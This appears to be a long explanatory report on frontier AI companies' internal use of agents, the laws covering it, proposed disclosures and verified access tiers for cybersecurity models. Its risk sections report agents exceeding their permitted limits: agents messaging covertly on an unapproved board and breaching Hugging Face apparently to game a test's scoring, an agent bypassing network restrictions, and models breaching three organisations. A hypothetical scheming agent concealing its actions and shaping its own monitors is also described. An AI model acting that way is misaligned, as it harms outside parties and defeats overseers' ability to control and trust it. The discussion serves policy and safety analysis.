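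Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR doesn't always accept Anthropic's conclusions, though. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report on the risks of automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey.

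### Seeing the output without the system

Mathematics is the field where outsiders can best judge a model they cannot use. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. They include a result on the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry.

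Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians can verify those proofs without trusting OpenAI or knowing anything about the model. They have to check the other manuscripts by reading them, and OpenAI warned that these could contain errors.

A correct proof shows that a theorem is true but leaves open most questions about the system that produced it. Nobody outside the company can rerun the model to learn how often it fails or how much human help and computing it needs. Its skill at proofs is also weak evidence of whether it can do other things, such as break into computers. The manuscripts are much better evidence than a company's rating of its own research, but only about the proofs they contain.

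### Risks to people who cannot use the system

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) criticises the habit of testing AI models only just before release. Testing at that point makes sense for cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users, but a powerful model can harm outsiders earlier. Thieves could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or it could pursue unintended goals during training or internal use. Even if the company stops using the model, the danger of theft lasts as long as the weights exist.

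The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, during a hacking test of OpenAI's agents, confirmed part of this. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed were isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to work out how the test scored them. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test and had no control over its conditions.

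GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the breach alongside the unreleased model, so secrecy alone does not explain it. The breach also complicates METR's advice to test models for dangerous capabilities earlier, because it happened during such a test.

OpenAI responded by shutting down the service that ran its training environments and bringing it back with tighter restrictions. Its two-week training pause applied to reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. In September an agent in another training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

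Anthropic had a similar failure. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model got into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Those organisations bore the risk of Anthropic's research, much as Hugging Face had borne the risk of OpenAI's.

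### Could a misaligned agent spread through the research process?

Stix and colleagues are more worried about an agent that causes no visible incident. A *misaligned* system pursues goals its developers did not intend, for example because they mistakenly rewarded the wrong behaviour. A *scheming* system does so covertly and strategically.

In one hypothetical example, a company tells an agent to improve its AI research. The agent cuts the cost of training to a third, so the company trusts it with larger projects and more computing power. It then meets obstacles, such as ethics reviews or staff who want to change its goal. Getting around rules helps it succeed, and training rewards success, so the habit grows stronger. The agent learns to conceal what it does, because developers would stop it if they noticed. Eventually it writes much of the code for its successors and for the systems that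 monitor them, and the developers can no longer reliably remove it.

Some evidence supports the early steps. The July agents had a narrow goal and went far outside their permitted limits to pursue it, as the hypothetical agent does at the start. The later steps, lasting concealment and influence over successors, remain conjecture. By 2025, researchers had observed scheming only in controlled settings, and Stix and colleagues themselves call that scheming incompetent.

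Humans also still direct the research. Employees told METR that AI advances it mainly by assisting people rather than by working fully autonomously. An agent that can't choose the company's projects has less opportunity to steer them. It can still write faulty code, which people have to catch in review. Review is the slowest step in Anthropic's process, so a company that checked less to speed up its work would lose one of its main protections.

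The main question is whether monitoring would catch an agent that was trying to avoid it. A record with no incidents doesn't settle this, because an agent that evaded monitoring would leave the same record. The concern about undetected scheming is therefore hard to disprove, which is a weakness in the argument as well as a reason for caution. A developer could get better evidence by placing agents with a known hidden goal among its ordinary ones and publishing how often its monitors found them.

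OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his own warning about the general danger alongside the company's September figures, and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

### Could a company gain power unseen?

The other argument in *AI Behind Closed Doors* applies even if no system is misaligned. A company whose agents speed up its research could get far ahead of everyone else, and if the gains came from better software, outsiders would see no unusual data centre construction. The company could then have the equivalent of a huge expert workforce, and hacking and persuasion skills that few states could match. Regulators would be slow to react. A small group of executives with unrestricted access could even use the system against an elected government, since they would need far fewer human accomplices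 than earlier plotters.

The claim that outsiders might not notice has held up fairly well. METR found that faster growth in computing did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, so anyone watching only its chips would have missed it. thezvi argues that the public models alone are consistent with steady progress apart from one jump at Mythos, and that the faster trend appears only when the unreleased models are counted. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. Outsiders know about them because Anthropic gave METR access, which Anthropic could have refused, whatever the law may later require.

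A company that speeds up its research is still far from unchecked power. It would have to keep its lead, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both using agents to speed up research. Stix and colleagues also expected companies to sell less of their best technology to keep it from competitors. Anthropic instead kept selling Fable, the public counterpart of Mythos, and the revenue helps pay for its computing.

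The leader's advantage depends heavily on whether the research loop produces results faster than rivals can copy or rediscover them. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress at Anthropic over the next twelve months but had little confidence in that judgement.

The coup scenario depends mostly on people, since it requires executives willing to attempt a coup and a company in which nobody could stop them. To judge that risk, it would be more useful to know how many employees can use the strongest model without safeguards, and who reads the records of what they ask it, than to know how many agents there are.

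### The case for using agents internally first

Developers can reply that somebody has to use a new agent first and that their own staff are the best people to do it. Staff know the system, can keep complete records, and can switch it off without disrupting a customer's business. Stix and colleagues accept part of this argument. They commend OpenAI for its caution with Voice Engine, a speech model that the company held back for more than a year while it used an early version to research safety and design safeguards. Internal tests also exposed the unreliability of GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer could use it.

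Staff, however, try a narrower range of tasks and tricks than outside users do, and externally deployed systems usually go through more rounds of testing. Staff who depend on an agent to meet their deadlines may also tolerate faults that an outside user would report.

METR's January 2025 proposal fits the reply quite well, because it asks developers to test for dangerous capabilities before *widespread* internal use and to monitor that use. A trial by a small team in a sealed environment is a good way to find faults. The reply is much less convincing when 30,000 agents are working at once on the company's own research and engineering, because by then a fault can do damage before anyone finds it.

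## Which rules reach agents used only inside a company?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires a company to publish a report on a new frontier model by the day it lets an outside party use the model. The duty applies even when only a few chosen partners get access, but not when only the company's own staff do. Under this rule, Anthropic's employees could work with an early version of Mythos Preview for six weeks before a public report was due.

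Most AI rules take effect on release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces this to product-safety law, which assumes that a firm develops a product and then sells it, and that the danger begins with the sale. That assumption works well enough for simple products such as kettles. Release also gives regulators information they don't have to gather themselves, because customers complain, researchers run tests and competitors look for faults. Regulators get none of this information about an agent that stays inside the company.

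Other industries face checks much earlier. The US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants, with live access to monitoring data. Drug companies must submit detailed plans to the Food and Drug Administration before they begin trials in people.

### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper compared four texts: the EU AI Act with its Code of Practice for general-purpose models, California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill introduced in September 2025. They found the same three gaps in all four.

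Some rules are unclear about whether they cover internal use, and the Senate bill is the clearest example. It would require developers of advanced AI to give the government code, training data and model weights on request, and would forbid them to deploy a model that breaks the rules. But it defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody. A company that trained a very large model and used it only to automate its own research would arguably have to comply with the government's requests, but the ban would not apply to it.

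Legislators could close this gap by basing the duty on what a system does, for example whether it does work the company relies on or has access to sensitive infrastructure. Regulators would then have to trust the company's description of what the system does. Alternatively, the duty could begin once a model has used a set amount of computing power. That is easier to verify, but it could catch harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

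Another gap is that companies assess a model at fixed moments while an internal system keeps changing. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then trains further every day throughout February while connecting it to new tools and changing how staff use it. By March its abilities may be very different, but if the company judged each change too small to matter, the company has had nothing to disclose. The EU's Code of Practice ties new assessments to changes in a model rather than to the calendar, but the developer still decides which changes are material.

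The third gap is a lack of information. Under the Senate bill, officials could demand a model's weights, but they would first have to know that the model existed and which company had it. A company could run a powerful internal system for years, in breach of its duty to cooperate, and officials might learn of it only from a whistleblower or an eventual release. This gap seems the hardest to close, because better definitions don't help regulators find undisclosed systems.

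### Does the EU AI Act cover internal use?

The EU's rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Act doesn't clearly state whether these rules cover a model that only its developer uses. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) sets out the arguments on both sides. Pistillo leans towards coverage but calls the question open.

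The EU AI Act's definitions suggest that it covers agents used only inside a company. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service in the EU, which includes supplying the system "for own use". A developer that gives an internal coding agent to staff in a European office appears to meet this definition. The Act also applies to foreign companies when people in the EU use a system's output. If an agent in California rewrote training software that engineers in Europe then used, the Act could apply even though the agent never ran in Europe.

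These provisions concern AI *systems*, meaning models together with the tools and software around them. The duties on severe risks apply to general-purpose *models*, and the Act covers those only once a company places them on the market. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, a model counts as placed on the market when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service. An agent cannot do much without tools, so nearly every internal agent is part of a system and would bring its model under the Act. The European Commission's guidelines also give a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market.

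One argument against coverage is that few people would say a company had marketed something it kept to itself. There is a better one in Recital 97, which lifts the duties on models that a company uses for "purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product" or service to others, so long as people's rights are not affected. Pistillo mentions this exemption only in a footnote, but a developer's lawyers would probably raise it first. It looks weak for an agent that writes much of the code for the next commercial model, but stronger for something like the unreleased model behind OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts, if the company used that model for nothing else.

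A developer could also point to the Act's exemption for systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo replies that a general model used for many jobs has no sole purpose, and that another recital treats product-oriented research separately. He distinguishes the two kinds of research by analogy with the EU's chemicals law, where scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can run at full production scale. On this reading, a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, to study it in the laboratory, would be exempt, but an agent that makes the company's training runs more efficient would not.

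He admits the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale, whereas a training method discovered out of curiosity can end up in next year's product.

A further exemption covers research, testing and development before a system goes into service, so it ends when staff start using the system for real work. Kwon and Casper's objection applies here, because a model can pass from experiment to daily reliance with no clear date for the change.

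Even if the Act covers internal use, the benefit may be modest. Kwon and Casper expect European officials to receive mainly a general description of the company's safety procedures, plus reports of serious incidents. Under the Code of Practice, the detailed report on a model's abilities and test results is due only when a company places the model on the market. But if Recital 97 treats an internal agent's model as already on the market, the detailed report should be due as well, and whether the Act covers internal use would matter considerably more.

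### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's law is clearer, because SB 53 explicitly mentions internal use. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2026. The main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

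Such a developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The framework must also explain how the developer reviews its safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". The act doesn't define "extensively", so a company could use an agent for much of its research and argue that this use wasn't extensive.

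The developer must then send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due quarterly unless the developer proposes another reasonable schedule in writing. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

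The public doesn't see these summaries, because the act exempts them from California's public records law and requires the Office to restrict access to staff who need them. From 2027 the Office must produce an anonymised annual report on safety incidents, but the act requires no equivalent for the summaries. Kwon and Casper's main criticism is that officials get the developer's conclusions without the test data behind them and have no independent way to check them.

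The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including false statements and a developer's failure to follow its own framework. A voluntary promise therefore becomes enforceable once the developer publishes it. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the main duties cover, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

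The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 shows how much the last of these changes matters. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The only category that might fit is a model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did use an unapproved message board, but OpenAI could argue that they were pursuing a test score and not deceiving the company. The law is meant to cover loss of control, but it could miss the best-documented case so far.

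SB 53 protects employees who report dangers if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of such incidents. They can go to the attorney general or a federal authority, and large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. If no outsider has seen a model, such an employee may be the only person who can tell officials that a summary is wrong.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kwon and Casper, writing in January 2026, read it as copying California's provisions on internal use almost word for word, including the undefined term "extensively". It also requires large developers to register with a state office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and to renew their registration every two years. Officials can use the register to see which companies to ask, but not which models those companies run. The act has no whistleblower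 protections of its own, and it applies only to models with some connection to New York.

| Law | In force | Duty on internal use | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Assess and reduce severe risks throughout a model's life, if the Act covers internal use | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Published framework; confidential risk summaries | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
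| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published framework; confidential risk summaries; registration | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315. Like the California and New York laws, it covers transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). It also provides for audits from 2028, which could supply the independent check that the other two states lack if auditors examine internal use as well as released products.

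California is also moving slowly towards outside checks. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that they regulate who may carry out an audit but don't require any developer to have one. Developers still have a reason to get an audit, because it can reduce their legal liability if their AI causes harm.

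On 18 November an expert group convened by Newsom recommended going much further. Its proposals include compulsory independent testing during training and development, a state power to order the emergency shutdown of a model, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The testing requirement and the cap would apply directly to internal agents. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) describes the package as an attempt to fill a gap in federal oversight. The legislature would have to pass the proposals into law before they bound anyone.

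### What developers could disclose

The state laws require summaries but don't list what they should contain. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose a list in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They count a model as internally deployed if staff use it for privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. This definition suits two-tier access better than the usual one, which covers only models that nobody outside the company can use. Under the usual definition, Mythos Preview would have stopped counting as internally deployed on the day Anthropic's partners got it, although Anthropic's own staff could still use it.

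Their questions cover a model's capabilities, its uses, the safeguards on it and the company's rules for staff. For example, they ask how long agents run without human steering, how much of the company's internal computing goes to these models, and roughly how many employees have access. They also ask whether the company has tried to make a model fool its own monitors. If a company will answer only a few questions, they would put these four first:

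- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor for, and what will it do if it sees one?
- Broadly, how do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training software does a human expert review, and how?

Anthropic has already answered part of the third question by publishing figures on the actions its monitors block. The answer to the last would probably be the most revealing, because a company in a hurry is most likely to cut human review.

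Charnock and colleagues want companies to give the public a general summary and give the details to trusted evaluators such as METR, or regulators such as the Office of Emergency Services and the EU's AI Office. A company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changed significantly. They prefer a regular report to a section in each new model's system card, because much internal work is unrelated to a particular release. To limit the paperwork, a company whose risks had barely changed could mostly reaffirm its previous safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its use.

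The company would still decide what counts as a significant change, which is the weakness Kwon and Casper found in existing law. The 90-day limit at least restricts how long a wrong judgement can go unreported.

One objection to all this is trade secrecy. The share of computing power that goes to internal models can reveal a company's research strategy, and a competitor that sees the share jump may speed up its own programme. Another objection is security, because a description of a company's monitors could help a thief, or a misaligned model that learned of it, evade them.

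Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can publish rounded or delayed figures and share the rest under confidentiality agreements, as audited firms in other industries do. They add that a company can fairly safely describe its methods for shaping a model's behaviour, but not its specific monitoring tools. Some experience supports confidential sharing. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

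The reply works better for reports to regulators than for reports to the public. Redaction could easily remove the most useful parts of a public summary, as it did when Anthropic redacted METR's November study. SB 53 allows redactions in published documents, but the developer must describe and justify them and keep the full version for five years.

Confidentiality also does little about a company's reluctance to learn bad news. A company that has to report whatever its tests find may test less thoroughly, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. I think they are too optimistic in arguing that companies have little incentive to mislead because their reports leave a written record. A record exposes a false statement only if somebody later learns the truth, and SB 53 excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

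*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) recommended regular reporting on internal models, as well as outside evaluation or oversight bodies. California law now requires reporting, but only in summary form. Outside evaluation still depends almost entirely on the companies' consent.

### The promises of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to accepting embedded outside evaluators in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for an extended period, instead of testing a finished model for a few weeks before release. The evaluator could see an internal system change from week to week without relying on the company's summary of it.

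Neither promise appears to have led to a published finding by December. METR's study of Anthropic comes closest, but it came out in November after eleven weeks of work, so METR must have started by mid-September. The study is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic already allowed than of what the promise changed.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each voluntarily gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a risk report in May. METR found that these models were about two months ahead of the public ones on average. The companies could decline to take part next time, but California may limit their freedom to refuse. Newsom's executive order of 18 September raised the possibility of placing state-approved verifiers on site at frontier companies.

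The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, and its signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of control. Companies must monitor their models during both training and deployment to keep them from hacking into systems or gaining unintended access. Internal teams check that this monitoring works, and then independent outside auditors do the same. An independent committee of the board reads the audit reports and makes the company fix any problems the auditors found.

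On paper, the Accord reaches internal agents better than SB 53 does because it covers training and includes an outside audit, but it has no enforcement mechanism. President Trump called it "morally binding", and some commentators have questioned how clear and strict its controls are. Apparently no audit had been published by December. Several of the companies already ran some of these controls, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies have changed anything until an auditor reports.

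The White House also set up a Super Intelligence Force, which first met in the last week of October, to consider whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies to account. That month it also asked companies to report AI incidents. If companies choose to respond, their reports could include cases below California's threshold, such as another break-in like the one in July. The request appears to have led to no published incident figures by December.

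The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, has stronger powers. It has opened an investigation of several leading AI companies, and the law firm Baker Botts expects it to compel documents and testimony from executives. Its powers over unfair or deceptive practices apply whether or not a company has released a model, so it could demand records of internal agents too. But such investigations usually start with conduct that is already known outside the company, and most internal use never becomes known.

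## How do outsiders get into the restricted tier?

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, outsiders now normally get access to a reserved agent by applying to a verification program. OpenAI began this in February 2026 for people who do security work, checking each applicant's identity and purpose. Anthropic began in April mostly by invitation, offering Mythos Preview to organisations whose software very many people depend on, and merged its invitation scheme into a verification program in October.

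### Project Glasswing's invitations

The launch partners listed in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and two security firms, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic describes the more than 40 other organisations only as ones that build or maintain critical software.

Software makers are a practical choice because their repairs also protect their customers. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a clinic that has never heard of Mythos gets the repair with its next update. Giving the clinic access would protect only the clinic, and its staff might not have time to act on the results.

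Partners had to use the model for defence, which covers more than searching for flaws. Anthropic reported that by June many were also using it to write fixes and check new software before release. Anthropic also listed penetration testing, a simulated attack on a system with its owner's consent, as a defensive use, so a program for defenders can still involve an agent breaking into systems.

The credits were large enough to matter. If Anthropic had divided the full $100 million equally among 50 organisations, each would have had $2 million, enough at Mythos Preview's prices to pay for 160 to 800 runs as long as the ones AISI allowed in its network test. Anthropic also promised to donate $4 million to open-source security organisations. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and free use of a model does little for people who have no time to check what it finds.

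When Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, it gave a clearer criterion: a successful attack on the partner's code could be catastrophic. It estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many of the new members were vendors whose code other organisations, including governments, rely on. The *Financial Times* reported that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were among the new members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

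Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, but the announcement did not specify those requirements or explain how an organisation could apply. Anthropic drew up the list of new members after several weeks of work with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described such selective access as a new centre of power in the industry.

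Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced security tools. Glasswing had about 200 members after its expansion, at most about 0.1% of that number. A company can't vet hundreds of thousands of candidates individually, so wider access needs published rules and an application form.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

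OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber had three levels by May 2026. Everyone with an account got GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with more precise safeguards, suited to work such as analysing malware or checking that a patch worked. A smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised penetration tests and similar work.

The two upper levels loosen the restrictions in different ways. For verified defenders, OpenAI relaxes the safeguard classifiers, but the model is still trained to refuse some requests. GPT-5.5-Cyber has been trained further to refuse less. OpenAI said this preview was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so the main change for its users was fewer refusals.

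An applicant describes the intended work, then goes through an identity check that requires a government identity document and basic business details. OpenAI also has rules about account security, because a thief who steals a verified user's login gets that user's privileges. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models had to turn on Advanced Account Security. An organisation could instead confirm that its staff log in by a phishing-resistant method, such as a physical key that won't work on a fake website.

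Even for verified users, OpenAI's safeguards block password theft, methods of hiding or keeping a foothold inside a system, the spread of malware, and attacks on other people's systems.

OpenAI's *Ζητήστε πρόσβαση στο Trusted Access for Cyber*, the Greek version of the application form, requires the customer to guarantee that its answers are true and to report any important change. The customer may give access only to its own staff who need it, and is responsible for everything done with the approved accounts. If someone uses those accounts in breach of the terms and a third party claims damages, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual cap on liability. Government bodies are exempt from this requirement where the law forbids them to accept it.

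OpenAI says on the form that it doesn't expect these measures to prevent every misuse. The contract mainly deters organisations with money and a reputation to lose, and would do much less to deter a criminal who had passed the identity check with false papers.

### Daybreak, and what Astra changed

Axios reported that by August many defenders were often being refused. That month OpenAI reorganised access into the two Daybreak tiers. Blue gives defenders general models with looser screening of security requests, and Red adds models that OpenAI has trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured how often each version completed requests for advanced and mostly offensive work, such as bypassing a login.

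| Version | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference to these requests, because GPT-5.6 Sol itself still refuses them after OpenAI removes the outer screening. But OpenAI chose difficult requests, so the test doesn't measure how much Blue helps with everyday defence. Completing a request also doesn't guarantee a good answer. On another OpenAI test, which involved searching for flaws and writing a report, GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI attributed to shorter and less detailed reports.

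OpenAI then tightened the access requirements for its strongest general models. In September it planned to extend GPT-6 Astra's security capabilities to more defenders through Blue. By the end of November it had only partly done so, according to its published rules.

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
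| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals only if the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval needed |

Independent researchers can apply for Blue but not for Red, though OpenAI makes a few exceptions. Without an exception, they can use GPT-6.2 Astra only as any other customer does, whereas in May a verified individual could get OpenAI's best general model with relaxed safeguards.

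Approval takes effect only when an administrator enables Daybreak for particular staff or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the setting is off by default, so the user must also switch it on. This is a sensible precaution, because an approved engineer doesn't need a model with weaker safeguards for help with a spreadsheet.

Since 1 September, OpenAI has required a hardware security key for every individual Daybreak account. It also strongly encourages users to have a second system review an agent's riskier actions before they happen, in case the agent oversteps its instructions.

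Daybreak access is for a customer's own internal work. A security company that wants to put OpenAI's models into its products must go through the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, whose members include Cloudflare and Cisco, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. A separate government version of Trusted Access covers defensive work for an approved public mission. Its terms prohibit offensive operations, and contractors may use it only for that mission.

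### One model sold as Fable and Mythos

Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, so Anthropic did not have to train a weaker one for the public. When Fable's classifiers flag a cybersecurity request, Opus 4.8 still answers instead, but Opus 5 now answers flagged biology requests. These older models have safeguards too, so the user may get a weaker answer or a refusal. An approved Mythos user can get the stronger model's answer to the same request if it falls within the kind of work Anthropic has approved.

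Anthropic can move the boundary between the two products by adjusting the classifiers, without retraining the model. Fable 5.1 allowed users to look for flaws in software, but the classifiers still diverted requests to turn a flaw into a working attack, run a penetration test, or search compiled programs for flaws. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, this change led to about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards in a typical coding session than under Fable 5.

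Blocks fell a further 55% with Fable 5.2, and Help Net Security reports that they fell about 60% for cybersecurity and about 40% for biology. If those two subjects accounted for nearly all the blocks, roughly three-quarters of the blocks under Fable 5.1 concerned cybersecurity (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%).

These figures measure convenience. Judging safety also requires knowing how many dangerous requests get past the new classifiers, because a looser classifier would block fewer requests even if it had become worse at catching dangerous ones.

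The classifiers also lower Fable's performance on work that isn't about security. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, although they are the same model. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks in which the safeguards intervened. For the 5.2 pair, the gap on a related test of scientific work was only 0.7 percentage points.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

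Until October 2026, Anthropic ran two separate schemes. Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Mythos, and the Cyber Verification Program let vetted security teams use the ordinary Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced a combined program with three tiers, all of which include Mythos. The tier determines how much of the model's capability the classifiers allow users to access.

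**Defense Access** is for people who investigate break-ins, analyse malicious software or check whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply, including volunteers who maintain open-source software and researchers who look for flaws in return for rewards. They need only a paid subscription, although subscribers to Pro, the cheapest paid plan, have to buy usage credits for Mythos. Individuals show an identity document and may have to take a live photograph, and organisations supply their legal name and registration number. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

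**Red Team Access** adds simulated attacks on systems that the applicant has permission to test. Only organisations can apply, and each can have up to 75 users. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for applicants, lists the evidence they must provide. A company with its own testing team must prove that it runs a proper security program and that its testers are skilled, name the team's leader, and confirm that someone with authority approves each test. A small testing firm must have been in business at least a year and employ at least two people with recognised qualifications. Every organisation must also confirm that it carries out background checks and controls its staff's devices. Anthropic aims to decide in two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews.

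**Specialized Access** has the fewest blocks and a limit of 25 users per organisation. It is for testing systems such as power grids, flight software and the networks that transfer money between banks. Applicants have to show what they can't do with Red Team Access. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic vets each applicant together with the US government. Glasswing members moved into this tier without a new review for the models they already used. Many would otherwise have had to prove they needed it, because Anthropic tells most operators of critical infrastructure that Defense Access is enough.

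To measure the effect of the tiers, Anthropic had Opus 5.5 attempt CyScenarioBench, the test of complete attacks, 50 times at each level, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). For users without approval, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first request. Under Defense Access they stopped 46, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they stopped none, and the model succeeded in 34, or 68%.

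That last figure almost equals the 67.6% that Opus 5.5 scored with its safeguards off, so on this test Red Team Access restores nearly all of the model's ability. The low score under Defense Access is mostly intended, since a team that analyses malicious software doesn't need to carry out a complete attack. But the four successes mean that verified individuals can sometimes complete one.

All three tiers forbid mass data destruction, attacks that overload a service, physical damage, extortion and election interference. Approval covers an organisation's own systems, but a security firm needs separate approval for each service it offers to clients. Those clients may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products whose customers can give the model their own instructions.

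Some organisations may be rejected for reasons other than weak security. According to the October version of the same help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns seem reasonable, but Anthropic doesn't list the countries or customers, so applicants can't easily predict its decision.

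### Other ways in

Biologists must apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program, because approval for security work leaves the biology safeguards in place. In the summer, Anthropic still limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models. Under the new program, approved scientists use Mythos with safeguards suited to professional research, but the cybersecurity restrictions remain.

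Anthropic developed this program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September. At that point only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit others. Its announcement of Mythos 5.1 has no list of required evidence for biologists comparable to the one for security teams. Organisations that may be eligible can sign up to be notified on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos access* page.

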